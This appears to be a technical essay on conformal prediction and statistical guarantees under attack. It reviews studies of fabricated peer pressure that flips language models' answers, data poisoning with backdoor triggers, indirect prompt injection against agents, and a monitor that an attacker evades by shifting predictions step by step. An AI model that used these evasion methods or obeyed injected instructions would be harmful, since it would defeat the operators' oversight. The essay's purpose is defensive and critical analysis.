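We can prove the guarantee by ranking the score of the new question's correct answer together with the other 99 scores, breaking ties at random. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely for this score. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 90/100.

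For n calibration scores ranked from smallest to largest and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight scores, a 90% target would need a ninth, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must contain every answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) states the guarantee for any score function and any sample size.

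The 90% coverage is an average over calibration samples as well as new questions. About 6% of calibration samples of size 99 give a threshold that covers fewer than 85% of new questions. A PAC risk bound instead limits the chance of drawing such a sample.

An attacker invalidates the step that makes all 100 ranks equally likely. Because the threshold is fixed before the new question arrives, an attacker who can choose the question, or change what the model reads alongside it, may be able to push the correct answer's score above the threshold every time, which would reduce coverage to zero. The false-alarm bound for the running example holds under adaptive choices because its assumption concerns each task given the history. The rank argument depends on an assumption about all 100 cases together, and choosing the last case based on the first 99 violates it.

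### Pressure from agreeing peers

In a system of several language models, each model often reads the others' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how this affects coverage using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

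The researchers calibrated the threshold on answers the models gave alone. They then repeated each question with a fabricated conversation in which six peers all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% with a 90% target, and to 86% with a 95% target. When the peers disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose slightly above 90%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 70% when the peers were unanimously wrong.

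Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with a prediction set that includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. A model working alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading its peers' responses, the model gives the correct answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70. The set now contains only the wrong answer, although the question hasn't changed.

A model's confidence when it answers alone is a poor predictor of how it will respond to peer pressure. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, answering alone, both gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.75. Peer pressure lowered this probability by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen.

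Average coverage can hide a larger drop on some questions. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to form one predictor. They then measured coverage on a targeted band, the tenth of the questions on which the predictor's probability for the correct answer was just high enough to pass the threshold. When they applied pressure to every question, coverage in the band fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%.

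They call the 76% coverage reassuring, but it is 14 percentage points below the promised level, so an operator who later learned the correct answers would probably notice the shortfall. The band also has only about 15 questions in each test split, and its coverage varied widely between splits.

Overall coverage reveals less of the damage when an attack targets fewer questions. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. The table compares four ways of choosing the 10%.

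| How the attacker chooses the questions | Change in their coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence when queried without pressure | −40.2 |
| Largest prediction sets | −37.9 |
| Lowest confidence of a different model | −36.4 |
| At random | −14.3 |

None of these methods requires an answer key, but the attacker still needs to know one wrong option for each question, because the fabricated peers always gave a wrong answer in these tests.

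### Reweighting and recalibration

If the mix of questions changes, a standard correction is to reweight the calibration data. Suppose hard questions make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the questions in use. Before finding the threshold, the operator can give each hard calibration question five times its normal weight and each easy one 5/9 of its normal weight. This restores coverage if the distribution of scores within each type of question has not changed.

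Peer pressure changes the scores but not the questions, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. The operator could treat the peer conversation as part of the question, but would then need to know how much more often each conversation occurs in use than in calibration. Hu and Su point out that this ratio is not fixed, because the attacker can change the conversation after seeing the operator's estimate.

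Setting a separate threshold for each model doesn't solve the problem either. Coverage still fell well below the 90% target for three of the four models.

Calibrating on answers given under pressure restores coverage. In Hu and Su's test of the pooled predictor, overall coverage returned to 90% and coverage in the targeted band rose from 47% to 84%. The prediction sets now included any answer with a probability of at least 0.009, down from 0.103, and their average size grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

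This repair makes the calibration cases resemble the attacked ones, so the operator has to know in advance what the attack looks like. An operator who could recognise the attacked questions could exclude them instead.

### Acting or escalating

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the size of a prediction set to determine whether a system acts without human approval. Three language models debate a question for four rounds and state a probability for every option after each round. The system averages these probabilities and builds a conformal set. It acts if the set contains one answer, refers the question to a person if it contains several, and triggers a full review if the set is empty.

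Models can debate and still agree on a wrong answer. In tests, the three models did so on 586 of 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. With a 95% coverage target, the final set contained more than one answer in 81.9% of these cases, so the rule would have referred those questions to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on the correct answer.

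Simpler rules did about as well. One that acted only when the top answer's average probability was at least 0.95 caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and referred just 26.8% of the correct agreements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the conformal rule's advantages are its coverage guarantee and the list of plausible answers it gives the reviewer.

That guarantee holds on average over exchangeable questions, at a round chosen in advance. It does not hold if the system acts at the first round in which only one answer remains. To get 95% coverage at whichever round the system stops, an operator could apply the Bonferroni correction and set a target of 98.75% for each of the four rounds, but this would make the sets larger.

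Coverage over all questions also gives little information about the few on which a system acts. On law questions, the rule that stops at the first single answer acted in only 6.2% of cases, so a 5% miss rate over all law questions could hold even if most of those answers were wrong. The rule was actually right on 90% of the answers it gave before the final round.

Hu and Su tested the same kind of rule under fabricated peer pressure. Among questions where the pressure changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, they counted how often the set contained only the wrong answer, which the system would then act on. The table gives the results for a 90% target and also includes a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

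| Predictor under pressure | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, targeted band | Changed answers on which the system would wrongly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 76% | 47% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 71% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 69% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 76% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 36% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63% | 30% | 71.4% |

The pooled predictor is closest to the system Wang and colleagues built. The attack invalidated its coverage guarantee, but the rule still avoided acting on the wrong answer in 88% of the changed cases. At the 95% target Wang and colleagues used for their main result, the rate of acting on the wrong answer fell from 12.1% to 1.9%.

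The two studies also used different models and questions, and Hu and Su took probabilities from the models' outputs instead of prompting the models to state them. Their results therefore do not show how often the original system would fail, but they do show that a single model can be much more vulnerable than the pool and that a larger model is not necessarily safer. Hu and Su advise operators not to let a system act on single-answer sets when an attacker could influence the peer messages.

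### A budget for the attack

Coverage can survive an attack if the attack can change the scores by at most a known amount. Suppose an attacker can raise the correct answer's score by at most 0.20. If the operator adds 0.20 to the threshold, any correct answer that scored below the old threshold before the attack will score below the new one after it, so coverage is still at least 90%. This holds even if the attacker knows the threshold. The attacker may alter the questions within this limit but must not choose them, because the original questions still have to be exchangeable with the calibration questions.

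The sets can grow quickly. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most two answers can have a probability of 0.42 or more. Raising the threshold by 0.20 admits every answer with a probability of at least 0.22, and there can be up to four of these. A budget of 0.42 would admit every possible answer. In Hu and Su's pooled predictor, where the original cutoff was 0.103, a budget of just over 0.10 would be enough.

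Most research on this problem concerns images and limits how much the input can change, for example by capping the change to each pixel. Asaf Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal prediction loses coverage under small changes to the input. Their remedy uses randomized smoothing, which limits the effect of such changes by averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of the input. Yan and colleagues later found ways to shrink the resulting prediction sets.

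*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead attacks the calibration data. If test inputs face the same kind of attack at the same strength, the scores are exchangeable again and the rank argument applies. A stronger attack during calibration raises the threshold, which increases both coverage and the size of the prediction sets.

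The operator usually doesn't know how strong a real attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore consider a tolerance band, such as coverage between 87% and 93% for a 90% target. For a given calibration attack, coverage stays in the band over a range of real attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts this range up but doesn't widen it. The range is narrower when the model is more sensitive to small changes and when more scores lie close to the threshold. An operator who prepares for strong attacks must accept unnecessarily large sets when attacks are weak or absent.

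Qian and Xing's result is an approximation for small changes, so it does not guarantee worst-case coverage. Their experiments use an attack that takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error. A more thorough search might find a more damaging change of the same size. They also find that training the model on attacked inputs makes the prediction sets smaller.

This kind of budget is hard to justify for peer messages, because a pixel can change by a small amount, but one added sentence can reverse a model's answer.

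### Adaptive conformal inference

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the corrections for limited or known departures from exchangeability fail when the data can change in arbitrary, unknown ways. A weaker guarantee is still possible for average coverage over a stream of cases, rather than for the probability of covering the next one.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve this by adjusting the permitted miss rate after every case. Let α(t) be the rate that the method uses to set the threshold for case t, and let err(t) be 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. For a target miss rate of 0.10, the update is

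α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(0.10 − err(t)),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.045, which tends to make the next set larger. A covered case raises it by 0.005. If α falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, and if α rises above 1, the set is empty.

The proof makes no assumption about the data:

1. When α is below 0, the set cannot miss, so α must rise. When α is above 1, the set must miss, so α must fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
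2. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives α(T + 1) − α(1) = γ(0.10 × T − number of misses).
3. The left side is limited, so the number of misses must stay close to 0.10 × T.

For a starting level of α(1), the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

With a step of 0.05, a starting level of 0.10 and 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019. The method therefore misses between 81 and 119 cases on every sequence, including one that an adaptive adversary chooses.

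The upper limit is even tighter. Since α starts at 0.10 and never falls below −0.05, misses can exceed the target by at most 0.15/0.05 = 3, so the method never misses more than 103 cases in 1,000. The mixture monitor in the running example permits 37 excess events over the same number of tasks. Adaptive conformal inference can keep a tighter limit because it can always avoid a miss by returning every possible answer.

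Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a smaller step of 0.005, which makes the sets more stable but loosens the bound for 1,000 cases to 0.181. Coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, a method with a fixed level lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis.

The method needs the true answer after every case. For many agent tasks, the operator learns it late or not at all. An attacker who can falsify this feedback can control α.

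### Which cases the method misses

The long-run guarantee limits the number of misses, but an attacker can still choose which payments are missed. Suppose the method returns a set of possible labels for each payment, and an attacker can disguise a fraudulent payment well enough to cause a miss whenever the set leaves out a label. The attacker disguises every tenth payment, always a large one. The nine covered payments before it raise α from 0.10 to 0.145, and the miss lowers it back to 0.10. The miss rate is exactly 10%, and every disguised payment escapes detection.

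The attacker can also concentrate misses in one run. After 180 covered payments in a row, α reaches 1.00, and the attacker can then cause 23 consecutive misses before α falls below 0. That total is fewer than three misses above the target for all 203 payments.

If the attacker tries to cause a miss on every payment, α soon falls below 0. About nine covered payments then bring α back to 0, where another miss is possible. From then on, nine out of ten sets contain every label and the tenth is wrong. The miss rate stays close to 10%, but the sets provide no useful information.

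Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that a rule can meet a long-run coverage target of 90% without looking at the data, by returning every possible answer in 90% of cases and an empty set in the other 10%.

Their own method rules this out with a stronger guarantee. Coverage must approach the target separately among cases that used a similar threshold, and also within each group the operator names in advance. The groups may overlap. The adversary can see all earlier cases but must choose the next one before the method draws its threshold.

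An operator who names large payments as a group can therefore prevent the attacker from concentrating all the misses there in the long run. The possible error within a group of n cases shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. With 100 large payments, 1/√n is 10 percentage points. The attacker can still concentrate misses in a group the operator did not name.

### How large the sets become

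Coverage alone is easy to achieve with large sets, so a useful method also has to keep them small. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies methods that predict an interval between 0 and 1 for each new number. It compares these methods with the shortest fixed interval that would have achieved the target coverage over the whole sequence.

An example with a 50% target shows why this standard is hard to meet. The first half of the sequence is spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. The second half is spread either between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 0.0001. The best fixed interval has a length of at most 0.01 if the second half extends to 1, and at most 0.0001 if it extends only to 0.0001.

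A method that covers half of all the numbers in a sequence must cover at least half of those in either the first or the second half. If it does so in the first half, its average interval over the whole sequence is at least 0.0025 long, which is 25 times the best length if the numbers later shrink. If it does so only in the second half and the numbers spread out, its average interval is at least 0.25 long, again 25 times the best length. The numbers in the first half don't reveal which case will follow. Neither sequence depends on what the method does, so even an oblivious attacker could choose between them.

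Srinivas proves a general trade-off between the size of the intervals and the number of misses. Let w be the smallest interval length that matters, and suppose the method's intervals must never be more than μ times as long as the best fixed interval. On some sequences, the number of misses must then exceed the target by a factor of order

log(1/w)/log μ.

When w is one millionth and μ is 10, this ratio is 6. It falls to 2 if intervals can be up to 1,000 times as long as the best one. Both figures omit a constant factor.

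A simple method achieves this trade-off, again up to a constant factor. It keeps the same interval until there are too many misses, then finds the shortest interval that would have worked so far and enlarges it by the factor μ. The method is deterministic, and its guarantee holds even if an adaptive adversary can predict every interval.

This trade-off disappears if the data are exchangeable, because a method can then keep its intervals no longer than the best fixed one with high probability while its coverage approaches the target. But no single method can have the best guarantees in both settings. Srinivas proves that any method that limits the length of its intervals on arbitrary sequences must miss too often on some sequences of independent data, so protection against an attacker can increase misses even when there is no attacker.

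The lower bound also applies to methods like adaptive conformal inference, whose coverage approaches the target on every sequence. On some sequences, their intervals must be far longer than the best fixed interval.

### The cost of a strict long-run limit

A strict limit on the number of misses has another drawback when the data are well behaved. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, compare each method with an ideal predictor based on the true distribution of the data, which covers each new case with probability exactly 90%. Over 10,000 independent cases, the ideal predictor misses 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.05 has to keep the number of misses between 981 and 1,003, so it keeps changing the size of its sets in response to chance variation.

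Gui and colleagues require the miss rate after T cases to be within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β means a stricter limit, and adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step corresponds to β = 1. They measure the loss by counting the cases that either the method or the ideal predictor covers, but not both.

For the best possible method, the number of disagreements grows like √T when β is at most 1/2 and like T^β when β is larger. Even without a long-run limit, any method has about √T disagreements while learning the right threshold from data, so a limit with β up to 1/2 does not change the growth rate. A larger β makes disagreements grow faster because the limit is then tighter than the random variation in the ideal predictor's own misses.

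The method that achieves this rate uses split conformal prediction until the next case might break the limit. If a miss would push the total too high, it returns every possible answer. If another covered case would push the total too low, it returns an empty set, which forces a miss.

Adaptive conformal inference can also use steps that shrink over time, but under certain assumptions about the scores, the number of disagreements over T cases then grows like T^((1+β)/2). With β = 1/2 and 10,000 cases, this is 1,000, compared with 100 for the best method, ignoring constants. In simulations with 250,000 cases, disagreements grew at about the predicted rates.

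The looser limit lets an attacker cause more misses. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, the method permits up to 50 misses above the target in 10,000 cases, compared with three for adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step of 0.05. An attacker who causes misses as quickly as possible will reach this limit, after which roughly nine out of ten prediction sets will contain every possible answer.

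## Common overclaims in published guarantees

A summary of a true theorem can mislead by leaving out a condition or using an everyday word in a technical sense. Five misreadings are common. Some come from the authors' own wording, and others are mistakes the authors try to prevent.

### A false-alarm bound offered as proof of detection

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters part of a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the attacker adds a small coloured patch to some photographs and labels them all "airliner". The trained model may then classify any picture with that patch as an airliner. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that "effectively poisoning a dataset ensures that the attack can be effectively detected".

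The test requires a dataset known to be clean. The test trains one model on that dataset and another on the suspect data, then builds a conformal prediction set from each model for the same image. It flags the image if the two sets have no label in common.

Suppose each set has a permitted miss rate of ε = 0.05. If both datasets are clean and the usual exchangeability condition holds, each set omits the true label with probability at most 5%, so the probability that the two sets share no label is at most 10%. Esfandiari and colleagues obtain a slightly smaller bound, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, by assuming the two samples are independent. But both samples include the same test image, so they cannot be independent if that image is random.

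This bound applies to false alarms whichever figure is used, because it concerns clean data. Yet the caption of the paper's main results table compares the missed-detection rate with a bound from the same corollary. A false-alarm bound cannot limit missed detections. E-valuator's guarantee, for example, still holds when its threshold is infinite and it detects nothing.

The paper's main theorem, which concerns poisoned data, bounds the probability that an item belongs to both prediction sets. The bound is (1 − ε)², or about 90% when ε = 0.05. Even if we read this as a limit on missed detections, it would allow the test to miss about nine poisoned images in ten.

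The test did much better than that in experiments. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it missed between 1.4% and 6.4% of poisoned images when the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. At the lowest poisoning rate, it missed 48% of them, and the model gave the attacker's label to 69% of patched images, compared with 10% when the training data were clean. Esfandiari and colleagues place this poisoning rate before the point where attacks jump from ineffective to effective.

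The argument about clean data supports a weaker claim, that if the suspect data are clean, the test flags an image with probability at most 10%.

### "Distribution-free" read as safe against adversaries

A distribution-free guarantee holds for any distribution of the data, but it still needs some other condition, such as exchangeability in conformal prediction.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, recognise that exchangeability fails in their setting. A language model writes a program, a verifier scores it on a few tests, and the model tries again. The system has to decide when to release a program. Cho and Sun describe their method as "a distribution-free decision layer", and it works as follows:

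1. Before deployment, collect wrong programs that nevertheless scored well. The pool in their main experiment contained 170 such scores.
2. Compare each new program's score with the pool. Its p-value is one plus the number of pool scores at least as high, divided by 171.
3. Turn the p-value into a multiplier for a running score, with smaller p-values giving larger multipliers. Release the program when the running score reaches 1/α.

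A program that passes every visible test still gets a p-value of 0.146, because 24 wrong programs in the pool also passed them all. Each perfect result multiplies the running score by about 1.56, so with α = 0.10, six in a row are enough for release.

If the null hypothesis is true and the system cannot reliably solve the task, the probability of releasing anything is at most α, provided that the pool is "conservative". A pool is conservative if, given everything that has happened on the task so far, the next program is no more likely to reach any given score than a random draw from the pool.

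One of Cho and Sun's examples suggests that the condition can fail without an attacker. On a pattern-matching task, all ten of the model's programs were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, giving a p-value of 0.216. If the condition held, ten such results in a row would have a probability of at most 0.216¹⁰, or about two in ten million. A more likely explanation is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so one high score makes another likely.

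Cho and Sun check their pool against held-out wrong programs from many tasks combined. This can reveal a pool that is too lenient on average, but not a task on which high scores repeat. The same problem arose with the one broken agent in ten, whose overall event rate was acceptable but whose rate given the past was not.

The pattern-matching task is presented as a success because the running score reached only 5.5 after ten attempts, below the release threshold of 10. But each attempt multiplied the score by about 1.185, so four more identical results would have released a wrong program. With α = 0.20, the threshold would have been 5, and the program would have been released on the tenth attempt.

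Cho and Sun also calculate how much the guarantee weakens when its assumptions are slightly violated. If each p-value's distribution can differ from the assumed one by up to 5 percentage points in total variation distance, and no multiplier exceeds 2, ten attempts raise the limit from 10% to 10% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 26%. They warn that such errors matter more in longer runs.

They make no claim about attackers. An attacker who could supply programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones could easily break the condition, since six such programs in a row would be enough. Their theorem supports the sentence "On a task the system cannot solve, the probability of release is at most α, as long as high scores are never more likely, given the history, than the pool implies."

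### An average read as a promise about each case

Conformal coverage is an average, so it can hide a much larger drop in coverage on the questions an attacker selects, as the peer-pressure experiments showed. Ordinary coverage supports the claim that, over repeated draws of calibration data and a new question, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

A reader can also apply an average to the wrong group of cases. Cho and Sun's α limits the share of unsolvable tasks on which the system releases a program. A user probably cares more about the share of released programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many tasks are unsolvable.

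Suppose α = 0.10 and the system releases a program on 77% of solvable tasks, the rate that Cho and Sun measured, and that all those programs are correct. If half of all tasks are unsolvable, up to 11% of released programs can be wrong. If nine tasks in ten are unsolvable, the figure is

(0.9 × 0.10)/(0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.77) ≈ 54%.

Cho and Sun derive the general formula and explain why the error rate among releases is hard to control directly. They later write that their bound "yields meaningful protection" against such errors. This is reasonable for their own test, in which the model produced a correct program at least once on 148 of 178 tasks, so the formula gives a limit of about 2.6%. The bound gives little protection when most tasks are beyond the system's ability.

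The test produced no releases on the 30 unsolved tasks at α = 0.10, which is compatible with a true release rate of up to 9.5% on such tasks. A sound summary of this part of the result is "The system releases a program on at most 10% of the tasks it cannot solve", with no figure for the reliability of released programs.

### A delay formula applied to an attacker who can choose the shift

For the running example, Lorden's formula gave a delay of about 90 tasks, assuming an attack rate of 0.30. The claim "the monitor detects attacks within about 90 tasks" omits that assumption. An attacker who chooses a rate just above 0.10 can go undetected for far longer.

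Cho and Sun prove a result with a similar structure, which gives a minimum probability that their system will release a program within T attempts when the task is solvable. They assume that, given the history, correct programs contribute at least a stated amount of evidence over those attempts. The more this evidence exceeds what a release requires, the higher the guaranteed probability.

Cho and Sun's guarantee is not an overclaim in their setting, because nobody there benefits from making correct programs look bad. Using the same theorem to promise that a monitor catches attacks would be an overclaim, because the attacker would control the amount of evidence and have an incentive to keep it small. Cho and Sun guard against this reading by proving that no rule can release often on solvable tasks and rarely on unsolvable ones if the two kinds of task produce nearly identical records.

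A claim about detection delay needs to specify the smallest attack it covers. For CUSUM with a threshold of one million, the drift argument supports an average delay of at most about 97 tasks if the attack keeps the event rate at 0.30 or more.

### An assumption that already contains the conclusion

An agent that reads web pages or emails may find instructions that an attacker has hidden there, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, propose a defence that acts when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending money:

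1. Remove the user's request from the agent's context and measure how much less likely the proposed action becomes. Do the same for each piece of outside text. A smaller model does these calculations to save time.
2. If a piece of outside text influences the action more than the user's request does, have another language model remove any instructions from it.
3. Delete the agent's reasoning after that piece of text and let the agent choose again.

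Their abstract states that this method "conditionally yields an exponentially small upper bound on the probability of selecting malicious actions". For a run of T steps with m possible malicious actions, the bound on the probability of a successful attack is

T × m × e^(−(β + γ)).

β is the log-probability margin of the right action over any malicious one when the cleaned text is absent, and γ is how much restoring that text adds to the margin. Kim and colleagues assume that both are positive.

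The proof assumes that the right action leads by a margin β without the cleaned text, and that the text adds γ to this margin. Each malicious action is then at most e^(−(β + γ)) times as likely as the right one. But an attacker whose instructions survive the cleaning makes γ negative, so the assumption about γ already includes most of what an operator wants to know, which is whether the cleaning worked.

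The word "exponentially" also means less here than in the Chernoff-Stein lemma, where the error shrinks exponentially as the tester collects more observations. In this bound, the exponential only converts a difference in log-probabilities into a ratio of probabilities, and the bound does not improve as the agent works longer.

With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound on the probability of a malicious action is 50 × e^(−(β + γ)). This exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, unless the margins β and γ add up to more than 3.9. Kim and colleagues write that the probability is exponentially suppressed whenever both margins are positive, but with margins of 0.1 each, the bound is 41.

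The proof also effectively assumes that no dangerous instruction goes undetected. If the method cleans nothing, any hidden instruction is still present when β is measured, so a positive β means that the agent resists the instruction unaided. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread instructions over several pieces of text so that none stands out.

They offer only indirect evidence for the margins. For β, they cite the agent's high success rate on ordinary tasks. For γ, they show that cleaning sharply reduces the influence of the injected text, though they state that this doesn't directly estimate the margin for every malicious action.

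Kim and colleagues qualify their claim with "conditionally" in the abstract and warn that the method "should not be treated as a standalone safety solution". But they overstate the guarantee in the proposition's title, "Exponential Decay of IPI Success" (IPI is indirect prompt injection), and in their remark about positive margins.

The proof supports the claim that if, at every step, the right action is at least 5,000 times as likely as each of five malicious ones, an attack on a ten-step task succeeds at most 1% of the time.

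The poisoning paper's definition of an "effective" attack contains a similar assumption. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an image, at a given threshold, if the clean model's prediction set leaves out the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains only that label. The two sets then have no label in common, which is the condition for flagging the image.

An attack can succeed in the ordinary sense without meeting this definition. Suppose the clean model gives the true label a p-value of 0.60 and the attacker's label 0.02, while the poisoned model gives them 0.08 and 0.50. The poisoned model ranks the attacker's label first. But at a threshold of 0.05, both models' prediction sets contain the true label, so the test does not flag the image, and the attack is not effective under the definition.

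The abstract mentions a precise definition of poisoning, but few readers would guess that "effectively" refers to attacks that trigger the test. A fair version would be "The test flags every image for which the poisoned model's set contains only one label and the clean model's set omits that label."

### ConfGuard's report of what its monitor cannot stop

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes the limits of its own guarantees in unusual detail. The paper's agent reads engine sensors and decides when to order maintenance. A model predicts each engine's remaining life in operating cycles, and an attacker can slightly alter the sensor readings to change the prediction.

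The monitor relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise and falls by at most one cycle with each cycle run. It compares each prediction with the median of up to 30 earlier predictions that it accepted, each adjusted for the time since it was made. If the difference is too large, the monitor refers the decision to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues use conformal prediction but write that its coverage guarantee "is void exactly when an attack is under way". They prove a separate false-alarm guarantee that, on average, the monitor refers at most 5% of an unattacked engine's decisions to a person. They add that this does not limit the rate for the worst engine. In tests on 100 simulated jet engines, the average rate was 2.3%, but the rate for an engine at the 90th percentile was about 7.6%.

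An attacker might, for example, try to make a healthy engine look close to failure without triggering the monitor, so that the agent orders needless maintenance. An attacker who alters only one prediction, after an untouched history, could do this at 4.6% of the points when the engine was healthy. A simpler monitor that only checks whether predictions lie in a fixed range would allow it at 52.9% of those points.

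An attacker who replans at every point obtained a needless maintenance order at 63.8% of the points when the engine was healthy. This attacker lowers each prediction by slightly less than the monitor allows. The monitor accepts the lowered prediction and adds it to the history it uses to judge the next one, so the range it accepts as normal gradually shifts.

Arunkumar and colleagues call these orders false alarms, meaning mistaken decisions by the agent. The monitor raised no alarm before the first harmful decision on any engine. The 0.638 is an upper bound on this kind of attack, because the study let the attacker set the prediction to any value that the permitted sensor changes could produce. With the fixed-range monitor, the same attacker succeeded at every healthy point.

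A partial remedy is to update the monitor's reference history only when a person inspects the engine. In tests, inspections every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate from 63.8% to 48.0%, but inspections every 50 cycles raised it to 65.5%. In another test, an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the system forced it to refer 96% of decisions to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues also use a second check, which compares the agent's decision with the one that a fixed rule derives from the prediction and rejects any mismatch. Hidden instructions never changed the decision in 300 attacked cases. They explain that this result is true by construction, because they define a successful attack by the same mismatch. They therefore present it as a test of their software, not as evidence that the defence withstands attacks.

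The abstract gives the 0.046 figure for a "covert attacker" without explaining that this attacker acts only once, and it omits the 0.638 figure. The printed maintenance rule also conflicts with both figures. It triggers immediate maintenance only if the upper end of the predicted range is below 25 cycles, but under the reported thresholds, an attacker could not bring the upper end below about 32 without being detected. The experiments therefore seem to have used a looser rule, probably one based on the lower end of the range.

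### How the authors might reply

The authors can reasonably defend their theorems by saying that their papers state every assumption, and Kim and colleagues can also point to the word "conditionally" in their abstract. This defence is weaker for an abstract that uses "effectively" in a special sense, because a reader has no reason to look for an assumption there. Adding the missing condition would take only one more clause.

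Every theorem has assumptions, and an operator can largely check those behind the 5% false-alarm bound in the running example before deployment. The margin γ in CausalArmor is harder to check because it depends on text that the attacker writes, so past measurements may not apply to the next attack. Cho and Sun's condition lies between these cases. An operator could test it on past failures by checking whether high scores repeat within a task.

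A partial guarantee is better than none when it rules out something that an attacker could otherwise do. ConfGuard's limit on each change forces a covert attacker to move a healthy engine's prediction in several steps, which gives an operator more time to notice the trend. By contrast, CausalArmor's bound does not rule out any particular attack while its margins are unknown.

Kim and colleagues' experiments are a better reason to use their method, CausalArmor. They tested it against a language model that read the agent's conversation with a customer and rewrote entries in a shop's database. The attack succeeded in 89% of cases without a defence and in 3.7% with CausalArmor. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 74% to 71%, though the agent took 38% longer. These figures come from one attacker and 115 tasks, so they don't bound a different attacker's success rate.

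A partial guarantee can also leave operators worse off if it leads them to remove another safeguard. Kim and colleagues recommend that operators still ask users to confirm high-risk actions and give agents only the access they need.
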